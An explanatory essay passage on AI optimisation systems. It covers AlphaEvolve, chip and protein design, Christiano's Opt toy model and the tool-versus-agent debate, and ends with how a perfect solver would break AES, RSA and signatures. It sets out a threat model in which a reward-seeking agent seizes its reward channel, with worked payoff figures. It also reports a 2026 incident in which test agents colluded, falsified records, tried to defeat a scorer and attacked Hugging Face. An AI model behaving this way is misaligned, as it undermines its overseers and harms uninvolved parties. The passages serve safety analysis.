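A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported uses outside the company. The logistics firm FM Logistic used AlphaEvolve to find routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones, saving more than 15,000 km a year. In a test problem about running an electricity grid, AlphaEvolve raised the share of a neural network's solutions that were workable from 14% to over 88%. It also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut scientists' errors in identifying genetic variants by 30%. Davis had seen little reason to expect AlphaEvolve to help science outside mathematics. The sequencing result is some evidence against him, although AlphaEvolve improved software there and didn't discover anything about genetics. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for Google Cloud customers in December 2025, and AlphaEvolve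 became generally available in July 2026.

### Cheaper copies and better formulations

Other groups quickly built similar systems. A common test is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) beat AlphaEvolve's result after fewer than 150 program evaluations. *Squeeze Evolve* (2026) did slightly better than AlphaEvolve with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

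In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) asked how much of code evolution's complexity is necessary. Their simpler method samples many programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of score, and has it write more.

| Method | Sum of the 26 radii |
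|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 |
| Squeeze Evolve, with open-weight models | 2.63590 |
| Random selection of earlier programs, $20 budget | 2.63590 |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 |
| OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve | 2.63429 |
| Many independent programs, $20 budget | 2.632 |

If the square were 1 m wide, the best and worst totals would differ by 4 mm across all 26 circles. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) claims ten new records on Packomania, a website that lists the best-known packings, using a single Python script at a cost of $28.

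Across nine mathematical problems, the method that shows the model earlier programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve was far ahead on one problem, where the goal is to have as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It reached 593, and neither simple method got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

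Gideoni and colleagues found that how a problem was formulated mattered more than how the system searched for solutions. On one problem, where a lower value is better, AlphaEvolve and all their methods had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large. People still formulate the problems, which took the experts in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues many months. The system in *ThetaEvolve* (2025) also depends on people to design an evaluator that leaves no loopholes.

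### The luck in a winning score

An evaluator's scores can be misleading even if it has no loophole. Suppose a user scores many designs whose true quality has a standard deviation of 3, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The design with the highest score is probably better than average, but random error probably raised its score too. If true quality and error both follow a normal distribution, on average only 3²/5², or 36%, of the top design's lead over the mean score reflects its true quality.

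| Designs scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107.7 | 102.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 112.5 | 104.5 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 116.2 | 105.8 | 10.4 |
| 100,000 | 121.9 | 107.9 | 14.0 |

The wider search finds better designs, but the winner's score rises by 14 points while its true quality rises by only 5. More accurate scoring can be a better use of money than more candidates. If the user can afford 4,000 measurements, scoring 4,000 designs once each gives a winner with a true quality of about 106.5. Scoring 1,000 designs four times each and averaging the results halves the error and raises the winner's true quality to about 108.1.

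Repeating a measurement helps only if the error changes each time. A simulator that gets a design wrong will usually make the same error on every run, so the user needs to check the design with a different simulator or an experiment.

Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in systems that design *scaffolds* for competition mathematics. A scaffold is a fixed sequence of calls to a language model. The search methods scored each scaffold only three times and picked the one with the best average. The winners' scores fell when the researchers scored them ten times. On test problems, all the winners did worse than a much simpler scaffold that asks the model for several answers and takes the most common one.

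### Chip layout

A modern chip contains large blocks called macros, many of them memory, and a great number of much smaller logic cells. Designers want to place the macros so that the chip is fast and small and uses little power, but they can't measure these qualities accurately until software has placed every cell and routed every wire. In 2021, Google researchers published a method in *Nature*, later named AlphaChip, that learns by trial and reward to place macros one at a time on a grid. Its objective is a *proxy cost*, a quick estimate based on how long the wires are, how densely the parts are packed, and how crowded the wiring is.

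With the settings given in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), a standard run of the public version of AlphaChip, Google's chip-layout system, tries about 51,000 layouts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 50 AlphaChip layouts that Google sent for manufacture in three generations of its AI chips, and seven more that it adopted in another processor. The list leaves out layouts that engineers rejected, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Goldie and colleagues, who developed AlphaChip, also describe a blind internal test on 20 blocks. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1, with the remaining blocks tied.

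Outside researchers dispute that AlphaChip is better than older methods. *The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) cites two evaluations in which AlphaChip did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Goldie and colleagues replied that one of the evaluations, by Cheng and colleagues, used far less computing power and left out AlphaChip's training on earlier chips. They added that Markov had co-written the other evaluation without saying so and worked for a company that sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the original AlphaChip paper and upheld it.

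Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with Google's own pre-trained model, newer chip technology and twice the suggested number of training rounds. Annealing and human experts still did better, with much less computing. They write that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the *Nature* paper was fully public. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmark results and didn't get them.

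Google uses AlphaChip's layouts in its own chips and has strong reasons to avoid poor ones, so the layouts probably work well. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also quotes MediaTek, a chipmaker that has extended the method. But use in real chips doesn't show that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned older method, and the public tests suggest that such a method might have done better.

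Quick proxy scores are a problem for the whole field. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that they often don't match the quality of the finished design. In the version published in 2025, Wang et al. ran six leading AI methods on 20 circuits and judged the final speed, power use and area unsatisfactory. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) argues for learning the score from human experts' layouts, which may reflect factors the usual formulas omit.

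### Protein design

Many medicines work by sticking to a particular protein in the body, and researchers now design new proteins, called *binders*, to do the same. In 2025, Martin Pacesa, Bruno Correia and colleagues described BindCraft, an open-source program that uses AlphaFold 2 to evaluate candidate binders. It changes a candidate's sequence to raise AlphaFold's confidence score for the fit between the binder and its target.

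A protein design can score well with AlphaFold and still fail in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, most proteins that researchers had optimised against AlphaFold alone didn't dissolve when bacteria made them. BindCraft therefore uses a second neural network to rewrite the parts of each design that don't touch the target, then rejects designs that fail further checks. When the team made the remaining designs in the laboratory, between 10% and 100% of them bound, depending on the target.

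The field has advanced quickly. In 2022, researchers typically had to test tens of thousands of designs per target, and well under 1% worked. RFdiffusion, an earlier method, was tested in 2023. Its developers tried 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% of them bound their target.

These percentages are hard to compare, because some targets are much easier than others and teams define success differently. RFdiffusion's developers counted a design as a success if it bound well enough at a concentration of 10 micromoles per litre, while a useful drug often must work at a thousandth of that or less. A binder may also stick to the wrong proteins or provoke the immune system, and AlphaFold's confidence score for the fit provides little information about either. But a laboratory can make and test a hundred designs within weeks, so researchers find out fairly soon when high-scoring designs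 fail.

### Materials

Computers can estimate whether a new crystal would be stable, but they can't work out how to make it. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, searched for recipes by experiment. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and its software used X-ray measurements to identify the product and choose the next recipe. In 2023, the team reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, counting a compound as made if it was more than half of the product.

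A group of chemists and physicists that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded that none of the 41 materials was new. They argued that the software had often misread the X-ray data, and that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same positions in the crystal at random. The simulations gave every atom its own fixed position, so an ordered version of a known compound looked like a new one. The A-Lab team replied that it had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that human experts could have analysed the data better.

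The same problem came up in 2025 with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures with requested properties. It proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that was supposed to have a stiffness of 200 gigapascals, but a laboratory made it and measured 169. The tantalum and chromium atoms were mixed, and the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data.

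Faster simulation doesn't correct errors of this kind. Google DeepMind reports that the software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its learned models of the forces between atoms run about four times faster. Its customers can then screen more compounds, but in the numerical example, going from 1,000 designs to 4,000 raises the winning design's true quality by less than one point.

### Where a better solver would help now

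A better solver would help most with software and digital circuits. Engineers can time a program or check that a new circuit computes the same function as the old one, and Google's results suggest that heavily optimised code can still be improved. A better solver would also help a delivery company plan routes, provided the company has accurate data on roads and travel times. Even with an exact evaluator, though, a better solver can have little practical value. In circle packing, for example, $20 of computing already gets very close to the best-known answer.

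Protein binders are probably the best case outside computing. The score is imperfect but predicts success often enough to be useful, and the laboratory test is quick. In chip layout, the accurate evaluation takes much longer than the proxy, so a solver that needed only a few hundred trials instead of 51,000 could use the accurate one throughout. For new materials, better X-ray analysis and simulations that allow for mixed atoms would probably help more than a stronger search.

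The sceptic's objection still holds for whole cells and for the effects of drugs on patients. Nobody has a simulator that can reliably predict whether a new drug will help people without harming them, and a clinical trial takes years and tests only a few candidates. A perfect solver could find the molecule with the highest score on any formula the researchers wrote, but they would still need a clinical trial to learn whether the formula was right.

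## Building an autonomous agent out of a solver

A solver can return a design for a fan blade or a molecule, which does nothing until someone makes it. It can also return a program that makes its own decisions once somebody connects it to a robot or a bank account. Two well-chosen requests are enough to get an autonomous agent from a solver that only answers questions.

### Two calls to Opt

In *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) imagines a magic box called Opt. The user gives it a program U that scores strings of n bits, and Opt returns the string with the highest score in only n times as long as it takes to run U once. If U takes a second to run and the answer is a program of a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, Opt needs a million seconds, which is about 12 days. Brute force would need 2 to the power of a million seconds.

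The post is about whether people could use this box to build an *aligned* AI, one that does what they want, or whether broad access to it would "result in doom". The box vaguely resembles modern machine learning, which also searches for a program that scores well.

The post sketches an unaligned agent in three steps and leaves out the details. Suppose the owner of a warehouse wants a robot to run it.

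1. The owner records a year of data from cameras and other sensors, along with every command the robot received. One stream of data is the *reward channel*, here a mark from 0 to 10 that a manager enters every hour.
2. The owner calls Opt to find a program M that predicts these data. U runs each candidate through the record and gives it more points the more probability it assigned to what happened next.
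3. The owner calls Opt again to find a *policy* π, a program that reads the sensors and chooses the robot's next command. U lets each candidate control a simulated robot inside M for 10,000 hours and returns the total of the marks that M predicts.

Both requests are precise, although the owner never had to define a well-run warehouse. Opt has answered only two questions, but its second answer, π, is an agent. Once the owner connects π to the real robot, π will choose commands for as long as it runs, with no more calls to Opt and nobody reading its plans. Limiting Opt to "yes" and "no" answers wouldn't prevent this, because the owner could still get π with the bit-by-bit trick.

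The agent can be no better than M, and M depends on the record. Two programs may predict a year of ordinary days equally well but give different predictions for a command that nobody has given. The search for π will then favour commands for which M predicts better effects than they would have, just as the search for a fan blade favoured shapes that the simulator modelled incorrectly. An owner who wants a capable agent therefore needs varied data, which even a perfect solver can't supply.

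### Why the agent may go after its reward

The second scoring program counts marks regardless of how the robot gets them. Suppose that honest work earns an average of 7 marks an hour, or 70,000 over 10,000 hours. Under another policy, the robot neglects the warehouse for the first 500 hours, earning 2 marks an hour, while it works to gain control of the marks. It then receives 10 an hour for the remaining 9,500 hours, for a total of 96,000. If M predicts that this will work, Opt will choose the second policy.

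The result depends on how far ahead the scoring program looks and on the risk of failure. Over 1,000 hours, honest work beats the takeover by 7,000 to 6,000, and the takeover does better only beyond about 1,300 hours. If the owner switches the robot off after a failed attempt, then over 10,000 hours the takeover is worth trying only if its chance of success is above about 73%. A stronger search finds policies that are better at gaining influence, which raises that chance and makes a takeover attempt more likely.

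An agent worries paulfchristiano when it has both a long time horizon and a reward channel that is hard to influence. The agent might just fake its marks if they were easy to change, but if they are well protected, it may have to acquire real influence over people and equipment to control them. It could do this without any hostility towards the manager, because the manager's wishes affect its score only through the marks.

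### An aligned agent at nearly the same price

*Aligning a toy model of optimization* poses the challenge of using Opt to build an AI that acquires influence as effectively as an unaligned AI would, but uses that influence to give people security and the resources to "reflect and grow wiser", and keeps following their instructions. The post also limits how much extra computation the aligned AI can use. Ideally, the extra share would shrink towards zero as the models become more complex. At worst, the aligned AI could use a fixed multiple of the unaligned AI's computation.

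Anyone with access to the box can build the two-call agent, so people who spent far more on a well-behaved agent would have to compete with others who hadn't. A comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* makes the similar but more general point that an AI system that doesn't try to find the best option will lose a fair fight, such as economic competition, against one that does.

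The post aims to find a second policy, π⁺, that answers questions using everything π knows. If π orders batteries every Tuesday and earns a high reward, there is probably a good reason to order them then, and π⁺ should be able to explain it. People could ask π⁺ what to do in any situation and get advice as effective as π's own actions. For this to work, someone must write a scoring program that rewards good answers and show that a suitable π⁺ is only slightly more complicated than π. "Everything π knows" has no exact definition yet, but the post suggests it means roughly what an ideal reasoner would believe after learning that π achieves a high reward.

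Other approaches to alignment need too many calls. In *iterated amplification*, copies of the current AI help a person judge work that the person couldn't judge alone. These judgements train the next AI, which helps judge its successor. Each round has a new judge and therefore a new scoring program, so it needs another call to Opt. Twenty rounds would take ten times as many calls as the unaligned agent. paulfchristiano told the commenter Wei Dai about a possible exception. If each AI is twice as long as the one that judges it, the calls take n, n/2, n/4 and so on units of computation, which adds up to less than 2n. But he thought a solution would more likely avoid amplification altogether.

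Ordinary machine learning improves a network in many small steps, and the current network can help to score the next step without a separate search. Wei Dai asked how anyone would know that a step hadn't made the network worse at scoring. The reply was to train the network with half the weight on the tasks people care about and half on the smaller tasks that come up in scoring. Two difficulties remain. The scoring tasks keep changing as the network does, and learning both jobs may be much harder than learning one.

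Wei Dai also suggested ignoring efficiency at first and looking for any aligned system, even one that calls Opt far more often. If nobody could find one, that would be fairly strong evidence that no efficient one exists. paulfchristiano was willing to allow a larger slowdown, but not an unlimited one. He asked whether a fast imitation of a human would count as a solution if efficiency didn't matter, and Wei Dai guessed that it wouldn't, because the imitation might have selfish goals.

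Nobody in the thread met the challenge. *Aligning a toy model of optimization* argues that a proof of impossibility would also be useful, because it would show what a solution to harder cases must look like. Such a proof would be only slightly bad news for machine learning, since training in small steps may be easier to align than Opt. The post also proposes an easier contest, in which brute force replaces Opt. The unaligned agent then needs about 2ⁿ runs of U instead of n, so an aligned rival can use far more computation and doesn't have to treat the search as a black box. If people can't compete even under these conditions, paulfchristiano would be relatively pessimistic about aligning machine learning.

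### Searching for inputs that make a policy misbehave

A solver can help test the agents it produces. Suppose the owner has a program that looks at a situation and the robot's response, and returns 1 if the response is bad. Opt can then search every possible situation for one that makes the policy π misbehave. If π misbehaves on only one particular 100-bit input, random testing would almost certainly miss it, but Opt would find it with about as much computation as 100 tests. If Opt finds a bad input, the owner doesn't run the policy. A commenter, Buck, pointed out that the worst outcome is then a system that does nothing, rather than a dangerous one.

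This guarantee requires a perfect solver. If a structure-dependent solver finds no bad input, one may still exist but be hard to find, as KataGo's weakness to ring attacks was.

Another commenter, Ofer, worried about programs that contain an optimiser of their own, with aims that differ from the user's. Such a program might recognise a test, behave well during it, and misbehave later. paulfchristiano answered that the search covers every input, so it will find any on which the program behaves badly, and that if there are none, there is no problem. This holds for a deterministic program, which can't tell a test from real use if both give it exactly the same input.

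Ofer then asked who would write the program that recognises bad behaviour. If people have to judge each response themselves, Opt has no U to search with. The reply was that Opt might supply most of the judging program too, or that the original request could include extra functions that make the policy easier to inspect. It gave no method for doing either. Whether it is bad to leave a crate by a door depends on whether the door is a fire exit and whether anyone will need it, so the judging program needs an accurate model of the consequences and an account of what people care about. The search takes almost no effort, but the owner still has to write a specification.

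### Wei Dai's ranking

Complexity theory also limits the search. Opt can find a flaw in a given policy, but the user can't directly request a policy with no flaws. To score a candidate on its worst behaviour, U would have to search every input, which would require calling Opt, and the definition of the box doesn't allow U to do that.

Suppose policies and inputs are both 100 bits long. If U tries every input by brute force, scoring one policy takes 1.3 × 10³⁰ checks. If U could call Opt, it would take 100, and the whole search would take about 10,000. The restriction on calling Opt applies only when Opt is a sealed box. If P equals NP and someone has an ordinary fast algorithm, they can put its code inside U.

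Wei Dai used the same idea to rank the tasks involved in building an aligned AI. The ranking is an analogy to complexity theory, because it relies partly on human judgement where complexity theory would use a program.

| Task | Form of the question | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Build an unaligned AI | Which program scores highest? | P, or at most NP |
| Confirm that a reported flaw is real | Is this a flaw in this design? | P |
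| Check a design for flaws | Does this design have any flaw? | NP or co-NP |
| Design an aligned AI | Is there a design with no flaw? | Σ₂P |
| Determine that aligned AI is impossible | Does every design have a flaw? | Π₂P |
| Find a design with a clear argument that it is aligned | Is there a design whose argument passes a check? | NP |
| Find a clear argument that aligned AI is impossible | Is there an argument that passes a check? | NP |

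Co-NP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a "no" is easy to confirm. For example, a single flaw proves that a design isn't safe, but there may be no short proof that it has no flaws. Σ₂P and Π₂P are one level above NP and co-NP, because their questions combine "there is" with "for every".

Wei Dai illustrated the differences with cryptography. Finding a flaw in a cipher is an NP task, and individual researchers do it. Judging a cipher secure is a co-NP task, and people trust a cipher only after many have tried and failed to break it. Designing a fast and secure cipher is in Σ₂P, and governments sponsor contests for it that the whole field enters. Determining whether every cipher above a certain speed must be insecure is in Π₂P, and nobody even tries to do it.

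If the ranking is right, building the dangerous agent is an easier kind of problem than building the safe one, and Opt helps directly only with the first. Aligned AI might then also be impossible even if no short argument shows that it is. paulfchristiano was less worried by the complexity classes, arguing that even NP contains problems nobody can solve, so people have to rely on special structure in the problem in either case. paulfchristiano also argued that impossible design tasks often do have an argument that explains why they are impossible. The most useful row for someone with a solver is probably the design that comes with its own argument, since Opt could search for the design and the argument together. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for programs with proofs is a version of this.

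### Is a question-answerer already an agent?

In Christiano's construction, Opt stays passive and the user builds the agent. An older dispute concerns whether a powerful question-answerer could be passive at all.

*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that an AI needs goals to decide how to think. To give very good answers, it must choose which information to gather, which strategies to try, and perhaps how to improve its own code. A person who answers "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but the answer relies on a watch they chose to buy and skills they began to acquire as a baby. Yudkowsky argues that an AI's question-answering likewise can't be separated from the optimisation behind it. One of his examples of what could go wrong is an AI that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. He argues that "answer questions and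 do nothing else" is very hard to specify for a machine that is itself a physical object, though he doesn't claim that a safe oracle is impossible.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, replied with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. He called this kind of software a *tool*. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all existing software, so Karnofsky expected that they could run even a very general AI as a tool. If more data would help, the tool could recommend collecting it.

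*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a thread about this part of his essay, includes the reply that people can use tools to build agents. Another reply imagines a tool that works out how to bring about peace on earth and asks its user to press Enter, and two years later the only sound is crickets. The joke is about a badly specified goal, and a user who follows a plan without understanding it has much the same problem as someone who let an agent act on its own.

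A tool can also go wrong in how it presents an answer. In a discussion of *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, someone imagined a medical AI that cures a disease by giving the patient a report so frightening that the patient commits suicide. Someone replied that a tool would tend to choose its answer separately from how it presents it. A formal solver keeps these choices separate if U scores only the content of the answer, but not if U includes a prediction of how the reader will react.

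The writer Gwern doubts that people will stick to tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues first that agents are worth more money. If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading program's decision time, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the program's speed, so the firm has a strong reason to remove the supervisor. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, they once added a lot by choosing among the engines' suggestions, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

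Gwern's second argument is that agents also think better. A system that can choose its own data, decide how long to work on a problem and run its own experiments will learn faster than one that can't. An agent can always choose to just answer questions, so in principle it can match any tool, assuming it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Language models complicate the argument, because they learn most of what they know from a fixed body of text they didn't choose. But Gwern notes that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could already imitate agents well, so training on fixed data doesn't guarantee that a model will be only a tool.

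*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that it be made into an agent. Suppose its owner asks for the best plan that uses only the owner's resources. The most powerful resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan could be to let it act.

Karnofsky once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few experts were worried about AI. In a later essay for Open Philanthropy, he wrote that he had changed his mind after getting to know the field better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, restates the opposing view for current systems, arguing that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, and that companies want agents because their customers do.

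Karnofsky's description fits Opt exactly, since Opt takes fixed data, returns a string and stops. Yudkowsky's argument applies better to a real solver that has to decide how to spend its effort, although such a solver would seek resources in the outside world only if its goals extended beyond the search. *Oracle AI*, an entry in LessWrong's wiki, reports that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cautiously concluded that oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AI. It also links to several proposals for getting useful answers from an untrusted optimiser. But a safe oracle would not prevent the two-call construction, because Opt's second answer is an agent even if Opt itself is passive.

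### Agents in a scored test

Opt calculates, and its user decides whether to run the result. Many AI systems in use today don't separate these steps. Companies train language models on tasks that a program scores, and the models run code and use other software while they work. The program scores only the final answer, but the model may have spent days acting on real computers to produce it.

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers study how the agents had behaved. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the researchers came from another such organisation, Redwood Research.

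The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent has to get into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the *flag*, as proof. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way. This was unintentional, and the agents weren't told which programs these were. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days.

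Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents took less than four hours to develop a way to produce the right flag for any task without doing it.

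The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in any way other than the intended one. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat it. They tried to replace the programs they were meant to attack, interfere with the scoring, and falsify the records. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators studied contain falsified entries, all of which seem to have been small trials.

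The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. Greenblatt reports that the most common reason in their written reasoning was the hope of finding information there about how the scorer worked, ahead of finding solutions to particular tasks or gaining access to equipment and accounts. More than 90% of 533 agents already using the message board took part. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to join.

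### What the incident says about solvers

The July agents did something close to what paulfchristiano had predicted for the two-call agent. A program scored their work, and when they couldn't earn the score, they tried to gain influence over the scoring. This was specification gaming that went far beyond the test and harmed a company unconnected to it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

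But the agents weren't simply maximising their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and one researcher noted that they had been trained to cooperate in certain cases. The agents also had a wrong model of the scorer. A two-call agent whose M predicted the reward correctly would have submitted the flag in the first few hours and would have had no reason to attack anyone.

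Nobody has shown how the behaviour arose. The agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to answer, among other questions, whether such behaviour can be traced to particular rounds of training that rewarded it. Until someone traces it, the incident is only weak evidence that training on automatically scored tasks produces agents that target the scorer.

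The evidence about the agents' motives is also limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was behind the rest. The records were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to that same model, which made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

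The case provides little evidence about a solver that only runs U and returns a string. Such a solver has no network to explore and nobody to exchange messages with. If a task has no solution, the solver can return its best failed attempt and stop. The July agents could look for a solution anywhere their software could reach, and an honest report that the task was impossible wouldn't have earned them a pass. A company that wants the safety of a formal solver therefore has to restrict what the system can do during the search as well as the form of its answer.

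The incident also shows how much a search for bad inputs would have to cover. An agent working alone on a solvable task might have done none of this. The agents were responding to an impossible task, a paper that misled them about the scorer, and thousands of messages from other agents. A tester would have had to think of all three, or have a solver strong enough to find the combination.

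## Codes, software security and weapons

The owner of a solver can use it to do harm without turning it into an agent. They can ask it for the key to someone else's messages, or for an input that makes a bank's software misbehave.

### What a perfect solver would break

Most encrypted data passes through a cipher such as AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which scrambles a message with a secret key of at least 128 bits. Suppose an eavesdropper has intercepted an encrypted file and knows its opening, because all files of that type start the same way. The scoring program takes a 128-bit string, encrypts the known opening with it, and returns 1 if the result matches the intercepted data. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks. If the eavesdropper knows only one block, on average about one wrong key will also fit by chance, but with two blocks the right key is almost certainly the only one that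 fits.

A brute-force search for a 128-bit key may have to try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is Encryption Doomed?*, this could take every computer on Earth trillions of years. With the bit-by-bit trick, a perfect solver can find the key by answering about 128 yes-or-no questions. A 256-bit key would square the number of possibilities for brute force but add only 128 questions for the solver.

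Public-key encryption would fail too. It lets strangers communicate privately, because anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. In RSA, a widely used system, the published key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Multiplying two numbers quickly shows whether they are the right factors, so a perfect solver could find a 1,024-bit prime with about 1,024 yes-or-no questions.

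A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can make but that anyone can check by running a program. An attacker could use that program as U and ask for a string it accepts as a bank's signature on a forged payment. Software updates carry signatures too, so the attacker could pass off malicious code as an update from a phone's manufacturer.

The *one-time pad* would stay secure even if P equalled NP, although Quanta Magazine writes that all encryption would then be easy to crack. Suppose a general sends the time of an attack, 0600, and hides it by adding a random pad, 7351, digit by digit without carrying. The encrypted message is 7951. A perfect solver can find the pad 7351, but it can also find the pad 5621, which turns 7951 into 2330. Every possible time has a pad that fits, so the solver can't tell which time is the real one. The drawback is that the pad must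 be as long as the message, and the two sides must share it secretly in advance and use it only once.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Codes could fail even if P and NP are different. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five possible worlds, any of which might be ours. Impagliazzo imagined a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem that Grouse can solve but Gauss can't. A code needs the same kind of problem, because the legitimate user must know an answer that eavesdroppers can't find.

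| World | What is true there | Private messages by computer | Digital signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly enough | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard NP problems exist, but finding one is itself hard | No | No |
| Pessiland | Anyone can make hard problems, but not together with their answers | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Some calculations are easy to do and hard to reverse | Only between people who already share a secret | Yes |
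| Cryptomania | Strangers can agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes |

In Algorithmica, everyone has something close to a perfect solver. Programmers would only have to specify what the output should look like, and the computer would find it. Keeping an encryption method secret wouldn't help, because a computer could reconstruct the method from a few samples of plain and encrypted text. People couldn't prove who they were with a password or any other information. They would need a physical measurement, such as a fingerprint, and a tamper-proof line from the sensor.

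A solver doesn't have to be perfect to destroy cryptography. In Heuristica, some problems would defeat the solver, but users would have to spend about as long finding one as an eavesdropper would spend solving it. Impagliazzo points out that attackers are usually willing to put in far more effort than legitimate users routinely do. He considered Pessiland the worst world, because many useful problems would remain unsolvable there but nobody could build a code out of them.

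A breakthrough against public-key systems alone would leave people in much the same position as in Minicrypt, where a browser couldn't set up a private connection to a shop it had never dealt with. Mobile networks already work without this ability, since the operator and the SIM card share a secret key before the customer buys the card.

Impagliazzo thought the real world looked most like Cryptomania, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995, every public-key system that experts trusted relied on factoring or closely related number problems. Experts had no theoretical reason to think these problems were hard, only a record of failed attempts to solve them. Cryptographers have since built systems on other problems, so a single discovery is less likely to break every public-key system.

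### Why keys are hard for real solvers

AES is much like the combination lock that gives no hints. Changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output. If the scoring program counts how many of a block's 128 bits match the intercepted data, a key with 127 correct bits will score about 64, the same as a random key. A solver that relies on structure therefore gets no signal that it is getting close.

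TechRadar's *'What AI mostly brings is persistence'* reports that an engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decode, in six hours, a letter that one of Napoleon's generals wrote in 1809. With ciphers of that period, a partly correct guess often produces fragments of words, which show where to look next. Success with them is therefore almost no evidence that AI can break AES.

A solver can also look for weaknesses in a cipher's design instead of guessing keys. With a 128-bit key, AES repeats its scrambling step, called a round, ten times, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer rounds. The best attacks listed in *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) take about 2¹⁶ steps for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2⁹⁹ for seven, because each extra round hides more of the cipher's structure. Against all ten rounds, the best published attack is only about four times faster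 than trying every key.

Public-key systems have more structure to exploit, because the public key must be mathematically related to the private one. In a common size of RSA key, the secret prime is 1,024 bits long. Mathematical ideas have reduced the work of finding it from the roughly 2¹⁰²⁴ steps needed to try every possibility to roughly 2¹¹² steps with known factoring methods, which is still impractical.

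### What AI systems found in 2026

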